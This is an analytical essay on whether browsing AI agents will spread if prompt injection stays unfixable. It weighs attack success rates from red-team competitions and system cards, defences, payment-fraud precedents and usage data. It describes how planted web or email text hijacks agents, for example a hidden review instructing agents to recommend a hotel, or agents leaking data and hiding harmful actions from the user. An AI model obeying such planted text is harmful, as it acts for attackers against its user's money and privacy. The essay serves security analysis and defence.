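# Forecasting the adoption of web-browsing AI agents if prompt injection is never fully fixed

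## What changes in a forecast when a security flaw is permanent?

In agentic browsing, an AI system called an agent operates websites on a person's behalf. It reads pages, logs in to accounts, fills in forms and buys things, whereas older chatbots only answered questions. OpenAI released a browser with such an agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. The agent looks at a page and then clicks and types much as the user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August 2026 and move its agentic browsing to the ChatGPT desktop app. That app gained a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and a second browser, on OpenAI's servers, where agents work remotely.

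Text on a web page can take control of these agents, and their makers do not expect to eliminate this weakness. The forecasting question is whether people will trust their errands and bank cards to software that strangers can sometimes steer. Payment cards and online banking are the obvious precedent, since both spread even though criminals kept stealing through them. How well this precedent applies depends on who lost money in those systems, who reimbursed them, and whether users of agents have similar protection.

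### A hotel search with a stranger's instructions in it

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under €120 a night. The agent opens a dozen listings, one of which has a guest review ending in white text on a white background. The text tells AI assistants that the hotel meets every requirement and that they should recommend it first. A person wouldn't see this text, but the agent reads it along with the prices and room descriptions. It may follow the instruction, and the user would then end up in a noisy hotel.

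In a prompt injection, someone plants text in content that an AI reads, and the text makes the AI do something its user did not ask for. A successful prompt injection is a hijack, because the agent then acts for the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing with planted text that makes an AI recommend it regardless of the user's preferences. It also describes a more harmful case, in which an agent answering overnight email sends the user's bank statements to a stranger.

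The trick is the same in both cases, but the agent's permissions differ. In one of its own tests, OpenAI put a malicious email in a user's inbox and then had the user ask the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email while doing this, mistook its text for a genuine instruction, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. After a security update, the agent caught that email and asked the user what to do, but OpenAI still expects to be working on the general problem for years.

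### Waiting for a fix, or living with the losses

A security flaw is permanent if defenders can make attacks on it rarer or more difficult but cannot rule them out. SQL injection, by contrast, can be fixed. In this attack, someone types database commands into a website's search box or login form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the commands whatever the visitor types. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a language model has no inherent way to tell data from instructions. The agency calls what remains a "residual risk", according to The Record, and organisations have to manage it through careful design and operation, which may mean giving agents less to do.

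Not everyone says prompt injection is unresolvable. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). This is a weaker claim that leads to a very different forecast, because an unresolved problem may still be fixed.

If a security flaw is temporary, forecasting adoption mostly means forecasting when the flaw will be fixed, which is a question for computer scientists. Cautious users, banks and employers wait for the fix, and adoption takes off soon after it arrives. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reasons roughly along these lines. It argues that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until there is a fundamental solution, and that the flaw could be a "showstopper" for agents that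 act autonomously online. If the fix never arrives, this reasoning implies that people will keep doing those tasks themselves.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that users will wait for a fix. If no fix is coming, they have to choose between using the agent as it is and doing without it. That choice depends on how often losses occur, how large they are, who bears them, and what the agent is worth to the user.

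In a hypothetical example, an agent saves its user $2 worth of time on each errand, but one errand in 5,000 ends in a hijack that costs $300. The average loss is 6 cents an errand, so the user comes out well ahead, and hijacks would have to be more than thirty times as common to erase the gain. If each hijack instead empties a savings account of $30,000, the average loss is $6 an errand, three times what the agent is worth, and using it no longer makes sense. Even that average understates the harm, since few people can easily absorb the loss of their savings. If a bank refunds the $30,000, the user is ahead again, but the bank takes the loss and will want to block the agent, charge for the risk or restrict what the agent can access.

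If the flaw is permanent, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a hijack, is only one input to the forecast. Two agents with the same rate can have quite different prospects for adoption if one can only compare hotels and the other can move savings. A refund rule can also change the forecast, even if the software stays the same.

OpenAI's own defences fit this second way of thinking fairly well. In December 2025 the company said it wanted to keep making exploitation harder, which should make hijacks rarer. By March 2026 its emphasis had moved towards limiting the damage a hijack can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Customers will sometimes succeed in lying to that worker, so the employer has other systems limit how much any one customer can get.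 Neither post covers who pays when an attack gets through, which mattered most in the savings example.

People who weigh losses against benefits can still be pessimistic about adoption. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem and doubts that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users at present. He would change his mind if there were much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Such limits are meant to reduce the size and frequency of losses, and developers could partly meet his condition without fixing the flaw.

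The two forecasts also differ in shape. An adoption curve shows the share of possible users who use a product over time. It typically forms an S, starting almost flat while a few enthusiasts try the product, steepening as others copy them, and flattening again once most people who will ever want it have it. If the flaw were temporary and everyone waited for the fix, the curve would stay near zero until the fix arrived and then rise. If the flaw is permanent, the curve can rise from the beginning, though perhaps more slowly and to a lower ceiling. Different tasks would probably have their own curves, with hotel comparisons well above bank transfers. The curve also depends on who counts as a user. Someone who tried an agent once and someone who lets it do the weekly shopping could both be counted, but a forecast that mixes them will make adoption look stronger than it is.

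### Scams as a precedent

OpenAI wrote on 22 December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money, information or access) on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". People still use the web despite scams, so if the comparison holds, they may also use agents despite hijacks. Since scammers mostly want money, the history of payment fraud can provide evidence, because banks have counted the losses and lawmakers have decided who bears them.

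The Decoder calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human inattention, trust and haste, and people can learn to be more careful. Prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models, which only the developer can change, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because humans do. This seems right about responsibility, but it matters less for the forecast. A cardholder whose bank refunds a theft has little reason to care whether the weak point was a gullible shop assistant or a badly designed magnetic stripe. The technical difference would matter if it changed the losses, and it might, because a con artist has to deceive people more or less one at a time, while a text that hijacks one copy of an agent may well hijack thousands of others.

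Past payment systems would serve here as a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster takes as a starting point. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to explain the idea with a mistake of his own, which Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces from an interview. Some fifty years earlier, he was writing a school textbook with a group of colleagues and asked each of them to write down when they would finish. Every answer, including the one from the group's curriculum expert, fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than about seven years. The group carried on and finished eight years later, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) records, and schools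 rarely used the textbook.

With good data, the method gives specific estimates. In 2004, consultants used cost overruns on 46 comparable rail projects to review the budget for a proposed Edinburgh tram line. The promoters had estimated about £320 million, including an allowance for things going wrong. Based on the earlier overruns, they needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance.

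Payment history cannot supply a probability the way the rail projects did, because it would be hard to find 46 insecure payment systems with good records of how far each one spread. It is still evidence against assuming that nobody, or everybody, will use a system with known security flaws, and it can suggest which conditions to check. It is least reliable where agents are most unusual. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* acknowledges that past cases may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman advised using more than one class and thinking again if they disagree. OpenAI has suggested another, the computer viruses of the early 2000s.

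The choice of cases can also mislead forecasters. Visa and PayPal come to mind at once because they survived. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that the similar projects people recall most easily are typically the successful ones, and recommends that forecasters include the failures. Online payment had many failures. Salon (2001) reported that close to a dozen companies had tried and failed to make digital currency work before PayPal's founders settled on the idea, and in August 2002 the Chicago Fed noted that many electronic ways for consumers to pay one another had never caught on.

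Fraud led some of these services to close, but not all. Bank One, an American bank, found that fraud on its eMoneyMail service was too high to justify the cost of running it, according to American Banker's *Citi to Pull the Plug on c2it Next Month*. Citigroup's c2it, the subject of that article, closed in 2003, apparently for a different reason. It had a little over 350,000 accounts at its peak, against PayPal's 31.1 million, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch attributed the closure to PayPal's early dominance. Flooz, an online gift currency, is harder to classify. The company blamed the capital markets and a slowing economy when it shut down in 2001, but its chief also told Digital Commerce 360 that a crime ring had used stolen card numbers to defraud it of $300,000.

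PayPal survived fraud and eMoneyMail did not, which suggests forecasting the adoption of agentic browsing separately from the success of any one product. Paying online became ordinary even though fraud destroyed some of the services that offered it, and agentic browsing could likewise spread while several of the companies that sell it fail. The closure of Atlas is therefore weak evidence against the adoption of agents, especially since OpenAI kept the function and moved it elsewhere.

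### When a card payment goes wrong

Whether a payment system survives fraud depends a good deal on who bears the loss, and a card payment involves several parties who could. The customer, or cardholder, gets the card from an issuing bank, which holds the customer's account or extends the credit. The merchant is the shop or hotel, and the merchant's bank handles its card takings. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. According to Mastercard, when the customer taps a card, the shop's terminal sends the details to the merchant's bank, which passes a request through the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks that the money is there and sends back an approval, all within seconds.

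A card payment can also be reversed. This reversal, called a chargeback, starts when the customer disputes the payment with the issuing bank. That bank reclaims the money through the network from the merchant's bank, which normally takes it from the merchant. The customer doesn't have to find the thief or argue with the merchant. The merchant can fight the claim with evidence, such as proof that the guest did stay at the hotel.

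Much then depends on who made the payment. An unauthorised payment is made without the account holder's authority, such as with a stolen card number, and the customer can usually get the money back. In authorised payment fraud, the criminal deceives the account holder into making the payment, so the bank receives a valid instruction from the right customer with the right password. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) describes the British version, in which the fraudster poses as a genuine payee, and dates mandatory reimbursement there to 7 October 2024. Banks must now repay most victims who send money to scammers. The consumer group Which? says this change followed a decade of campaigning.

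In Britain in 2025, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5 per cent, to £703.4 million, while scams in which the victim sends the money grew by 19 per cent, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. It attributes the fall to investment in detection and prevention. Those controls are less effective when the customer believes the criminal's story.

A hijacked agent fits neither definition well. Suppose the text on the hotel page gets the agent to book a room that does not exist. The user gave the agent the card and asked for a hotel, so nobody stole the card number, and the text misled the agent rather than the user. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they complete a purchase, which will stop some of these bookings. But if the user glances at the request and clicks yes, the payment looks more like one the user authorised, which may weaken the claim to a refund.

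## How often does prompt injection succeed, and can the rate reach zero?

Refunds matter less if hijacks are very rare, and hardly at all if developers can rule them out. The NCSC doubts that developers can. Its argument is about how language models work, so it applies to every company's agents, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. In tests, the attack success rate has ranged from zero to more than 90 per cent, depending largely on who was attacking and how hard they tried.

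### Instructions and data in one stream of text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an NCSC technical director, attributes the difference between the two attacks to how each system processes its input. A database engine executes instructions and stores data, which are different operations, so parameterised queries can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a sequence. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's hotel review all enter that same sequence, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.

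Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or put markers around outside text. Both help, but the markers are also tokens, and the model may still give more weight to a persuasive passage.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection and other older flaws that let an attacker's data be treated as commands. Programmers contained those flaws by changing how software handles input, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious input. The fix for SQL injection relied on a formal grammar, which software uses to distinguish code from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

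This is a strong argument that training alone cannot provide a guarantee. It does not prove that the problem is permanent, because it applies to existing models, and someone may yet design one that takes its instructions through a separate channel. Telephone companies once sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice, where callers could forge them, and later moved the signals elsewhere. Nobody has found an equivalent change that works in general for AI, or shown that one is impossible. Prompt injection therefore has no known general fix, and calling it permanent is a forecast, though probably a safe one for the next few years.

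The argument also doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. A model could lack a firm boundary between instructions and data and still fail only once in a million readings. A human assistant reads an employer's note and a stranger's letter with the same eyes, yet seldom takes orders from the letter. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person in the same job.

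The history of SQL injection also has some bearing on adoption, because website owners adopted databases without waiting for them to be secure. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### What attackers achieve in tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only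 if the agent took a harmful action and then showed no sign of it in its reply to the user. Successes accumulated at a fairly constant rate, so the participants do not seem to have run out of ideas.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Participants could also try attacks, look at the responses and submit only the promising ones for judging, so the success rate is a share of submissions, not of all attempts. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and nearly 13 per cent succeeded.

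Only eight of the 41 scenarios had the agent working on screen with a mouse and keyboard. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, it reported a test specific to browsing, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone and 1.4 per cent of the time with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 per cent rate was a meaningful risk.

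For later models, Anthropic used scenarios with attacks by professional testers. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic released with the model in July, the attacker had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded with the safeguards on. These safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, scan what the agent reads for planted instructions and separately block actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

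| Model | Browser test | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with the strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 6.04% | 0.09% |
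| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

The two tests used different attacks, so the difference between 8.0 and 31.5 per cent is weak evidence of whether Claude became easier to hijack. Within each test, the newer model did better.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic traced 21 of the 29 successful attacks to sessions in which an older Claude model had answered in place of Fable 5.1. This happens when a filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biology. A user's risk therefore depends partly on the weakest model in the product, which may not be the one the user chose.

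Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a large improvement, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called it a big deal, but 129 scenarios are not many. If they were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios would still be consistent with seeing none (at 95 per cent confidence, from solving (1 − p)^129 = 0.05). They are not a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the tests left out. In the 110-scenario test, the testers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models, without adapting them to the models in the table.

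Gray Swan compiled a separate benchmark from its competitions. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards specific to prompt injection, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent. After Gray Swan added newer scenarios and attacks, Opus 5's figure rose to 4.8 per cent, while Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 per cent. The set-up had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.

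OpenAI's own tests gave broadly similar rates per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 2.94 to 3.77 per cent across the three GPT-5.6 models for attacks hidden in outside content.

### Stronger and more persistent attackers

By autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's competitions succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these low rates meant the problem was solved. They set 16 AI agents to attack each target, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 invented scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target took an action that the attacker wanted and the user had not asked for, even a harmless one.

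The most robust of the seven targets, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 per cent after the full 320. Three models that anyone can download resisted in 5 per cent or fewer after 150 tries. Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker in these tests. When weaker models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in nearly every scenario at 150 tries.

One leading model failed in a third of scenarios and another failed in none, but the tests differed in almost every respect that affects the result. Anthropic had its safeguards on, reused attacks and allowed ten attempts per scenario. Google DeepMind switched off the defences outside the model, let the attackers learn from each failure and gave them 32 times as many attempts. Its attackers also pursued harmless goals, such as logging a blood-pressure reading, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request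 to send someone's savings abroad. Neither result shows how the other company's model would have done on the same test.

A simple first estimate of the risk from repeated attempts assumes that each has the same independent chance p of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2 per cent of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. The formula therefore gives a 3.0 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, not far from the measured 2.0 per cent.

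The formula is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested on a graphical interface in February 2026. VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th without safeguards, or 57.1 per cent with them. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 99 per cent after 24 attempts. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack, while others resist almost every attempt. Repeated attempts therefore help attackers considerably but do not guarantee success in every scenario.

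An attacker's skill can matter even more than persistence. Anthropic tested two automated attackers against the same model, Opus 5, in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The first succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts. The second, a version that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 per cent. Scanning incoming text for planted instructions cut this to 18.21 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically generous to the attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios. Results for browsing may also differ.

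Low attack success rates have risen sharply like this before. Narisetty and colleagues recount how researchers in 2025 adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success, and defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. But even an adaptive attacker can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general automated attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but in only 36 per cent when the attacker kept to a single technique.

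Newer models are much harder to attack successfully. Against the same strong attacker, given 150 tries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3 per cent of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon in 87 per cent. But progress in AI also produces better attackers, so forecasters can't expect an attack success rate of zero on one test to last. It seems safer to assume a low rate that occasionally jumps when someone finds a new technique.

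### From a laboratory rate to a loss per user

Attackers are already trying prompt injection outside the laboratory. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Researchers have also hijacked products that people use. The security firm LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

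These reports show that the products were vulnerable and that some people want to exploit them, but not how many users have lost money. OpenAI wrote in March that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT failed because the agent refused to comply. Banks can calculate fraud losses as a share of payments, but there appears to be no comparable public figure for agents. The lack of one is only mildly reassuring. The competition's attackers had to hide their success from the user, and real victims might likewise put a bad booking down to chance. Criminals may also have made little effort so far because few agents have had access to much money.

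A laboratory rate answers a narrower question than most users would ask. Anthropic selects its browser environments so that the agent always encounters the attack, whereas on most real errands an agent presumably encounters none. The average loss per errand is roughly a product of four things:

loss per errand = share of errands that meet an attack × share of those attacks that succeed × share of hijacks that cost money × average cost

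The tests measure only the attack success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one errand in 10,000 meets an attack, 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and half of the hijacks cost the user $300. The average loss is then about 0.015 cents per errand, too little for users to notice. If instead one errand in 100 meets an attack and 34 per cent of attacks succeed, the average loss is 51 cents, or about a quarter of the value of an errand that saves the user $2. The loss is 3,400 times larger because the success rate is 34 times higher and attacks are 100 times more frequent, but nobody has measured the frequency of attacks well.

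Exposure to attacks will probably change too, because planting text on websites becomes more worthwhile as more agents have access to bank cards. A low loss rate among early users may therefore not hold for later ones. Anthropic points out that the same planted text can hijack many agents. Losses could come in bursts as a result, so a year with few losses would be weak evidence about the next. On the other hand, real attackers seldom know exactly which system they face, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone will notice them.

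### Designing for an agent that will sometimes be fooled

By March 2026, OpenAI had shifted towards limiting the damage from attacks because it no longer thought developers could rely on filtering out malicious text. The most effective attacks had come to resemble the way con artists manipulate people, so recognising them was much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

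OpenAI still trains its models to refuse such requests. But an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a harmful action for it to take, and the developer can concentrate on the action. A mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The mechanism doesn't need to determine whether the agent has been fooled.

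David C similarly recommends that organisations use fixed rules in ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He favours the principle that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person would have. Under this principle, an agent could not make payments while reading email from strangers. He suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

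Narisetty and colleagues compare several systems that check an agent's actions from outside the model, and the early results are good. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test while under attack, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. But an undefended agent completed 84 per cent, and CaMeL processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run. Another system, Progent, cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

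Those results mostly come from fixed sets of attacks, which made earlier defences look better than they were. The researchers therefore tried an attack adapted to Progent, and it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the standard attacks. That is encouraging, but it comes from one small experiment with a weak model and a single hand-written attack.

A rule enforced outside the model can make some losses impossible, which training cannot do. If a bank refuses any payment above $50 from an agent's card, and the bank's software works, a hijacked agent cannot make a larger payment, however often attacks succeed. TechRepublic reported that OpenAI had an AI agent run a vending machine in one of its offices, and that OpenAI's automated attacker got the agent to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. A fixed minimum price would have prevented that offer, but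 it would not have stopped the attacker from getting the agent to cancel another customer's order, which it also did.

Rules work less well when the harmful action looks like the one the user asked for. An agent that books hotels must be able to pay them, and it's hard to write a payment rule that separates good hotels from those promoted by planted reviews. A user asked to confirm the booking may not be able to tell them apart either. Spending limits also don't prevent data leaks, including those that some agentic browsers may allow from one site to another. A $50 cap would limit how much a hijacked agent could spend, but it would also block legitimate bookings above $50.

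## How far has agentic browsing spread, and has insecurity slowed it?

Browsing agents have a few million users or a potential audience of billions, depending on what counts as use. Chrome has 3.8 billion users, according to The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague*. Google has been adding an agent to the browser, but most of those users cannot switch it on yet, and some who can will only ever ask it to summarise an article. A hijacked agent can do much more harm to someone who lets it shop than to someone who only asks for summaries, so adoption figures are easier to interpret if they separate four levels of use.

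| Level of use | Example | What a hijack could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading pages | Summarising hotel reviews | Mislead the user |
| Acting while logged in | Answering email, editing documents | Leak private data or send messages in the user's name |
| Buying with approval of each purchase | Filling a basket and asking before paying | Put a bad purchase in front of a user who may not check it |
| Buying without approval | Reordering groceries when they run low | Spend money before anyone looks |

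Public evidence is fairly good for acting while logged in, thin for buying with approval, and almost absent for buying without it.

### Agents in familiar browsers and apps

In August 2026, Google made Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that summarises pages and answers questions about them, free to all Android users in the US. Only subscribers to its paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans also got auto browse, which operates websites for them (Dsilva, 2026, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*). Auto browse asks for confirmation before it completes certain sensitive actions (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). Google announced in July 2026 that another of its agents, Gemini Spark, can work through Chrome in accounts where the user is already logged in, if the user permits it (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*).

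In December, Google extended auto browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the US and India, although it sells the plan in more than 160 countries and territories. The restrictions may reflect the cost of running the agent as much as caution about hijacks. The Google executive who announced the change said he had used auto browse to fill in a school-lottery form more than ten pages long for his daughter (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). There appears to be no public figure for how many people use auto browse.

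In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, directly to the general public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as secure and private. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and that at launch it was open only to adults in the US. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) adds that it can order groceries and reports that some experts worry about privacy.

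Muse passed ChatGPT to become the top app in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) expects the next step to be harder, since shoppers would have to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method. The ranking shows that many people downloaded the app, but not how many let it buy anything or still use it.

Actual user counts are scarce. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists 6 million users for Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, though this may well be a count of installations. It also lists 50 million for ChatGPT and 2.4 million for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Those two figures are for paying subscribers, many of whom may never have used an agent.

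Websites can't easily count visits from AI agents, because agents work through ordinary browsers. When Wang and colleagues sent seven agents to a website they had built, bot detection from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, caught only one. The researchers' own software recognised all seven from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, so independent counts may become possible. For now, most of the evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell agents.

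### What Comet's users asked for

The fullest account of what people do with browsing agents comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), which used Perplexity's records to study Comet from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. Perplexity employed five of the six authors, and the sixth was at Harvard. The company has an interest in agents looking popular. It also kept the totals private and removed the numbers from the growth charts, so the study shows who used the agent and for what, but not how many people used it.

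The researchers drew three samples. The first covered all eligible Comet users, who numbered in the millions, and their hundreds of millions of queries. They used the second, of 100,000 Comet users, to infer occupations. The third covered 100,000 people who had used the agent and all their agentic queries. A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email, so ordinary searches and questions did not count. The study excluded business accounts and users who had opted out of data retention.

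People who got Perplexity's Comet browser early used its agent far more than those who got it later. Perplexity opened Comet in July to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list, in August to those paying $20, and on 2 October to everyone. The July group was 4.3 per cent of users but made 18.9 per cent of agentic queries, while the October group was 67.4 per cent of users and made 32.7 per cent. July users were twice as likely as October users to have tried the agent, and made nine times as many agentic queries per person.

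Most of the apparent gap between early and late users could be due to how long they had access, rather than to enthusiasts loving the product and most other people ignoring it. The figures are totals for the whole study, and the July group had access for 106 days, against 21 for the October group. Per day of access, the July group made only about 1.8 times as many queries as the October group, and the August group made about the same number as the October group. This correction is rough, because people joined throughout each period and new users may experiment more.

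Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing email, made up 36 per cent of agentic queries. Learning and research made up 21 per cent and shopping 10 per cent. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9 per cent. For shopping and travel, people often asked the agent to look for things but seldom to pay.

| What the user asked for | Share of all agentic queries |
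|---|---|
| Search for goods | 6.43% |
| Add goods to a basket | 1.77% |
| Buy goods | Under 0.45% |
| Buy services | 0.21% |
| Search for flights and other transport | 2.55% |
| Book flights and other transport | 0.26% |
| Search for lodging | 1.70% |
| Book lodging | 0.10% |

The figure for buying goods is an upper limit, because Yang and colleagues list only tasks that appear in more than 5 per cent of a category's queries, and buying is not listed for goods. Goods accounted for 8.94 per cent of all agentic queries, so buying them accounted for at most 0.45 per cent. Adding restaurant bookings, at 0.09 per cent, brings the total for buying and booking to at most 1.1 per cent, or about one agentic query in 90. An automated classifier assigned the task labels and agreed with human labels about 81 per cent of the time, so figures this small could be far from the true values. The figures also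 include requests that the agent may not have completed.

Few of Comet's users had the agent spend money, but having it act while logged in was much more common. Google's document tools, email services and LinkedIn together accounted for about a third of agentic queries, and people normally use all of these through a personal account. Comet's users were therefore giving an agent access to their private messages and files.

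### ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and the in-chat checkout

OpenAI had less success with ChatGPT Agent, which it launched in July 2025 to do tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. A person with knowledge of the effort told The Information, a technology news site, that the agent peaked around its launch at four million weekly users, about 11 per cent of the 35 million paying subscribers who used ChatGPT each week. A few months later it had fewer than one million. OpenAI had hoped that 10 per cent of all ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent, and it halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

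Weekly use measures adoption better than downloads do, and losing three-quarters of weekly users within months is a bad sign for any product. Some of those users may have moved to the agent in Atlas, which OpenAI released in October 2025. The figures also come from one anonymous source and describe an agent that ran on 2025 models.

Atlas lasted less than ten months, until August 2026. OpenAI moved the browser's agentic functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, and offered an extension for using ChatGPT inside Chrome. The closure notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, mentions security only as a reason to leave a browser that may no longer get updates, not as a reason for the closure. A simpler explanation is that few people wanted to switch browsers to get an agent, but OpenAI does not confirm this.

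The third retreat came in March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, which let people complete a purchase without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through it since November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers bought inside the chat at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's website. A senior Walmart official called the experience unsatisfying. Walmart then put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where customers pay through Walmart's system.

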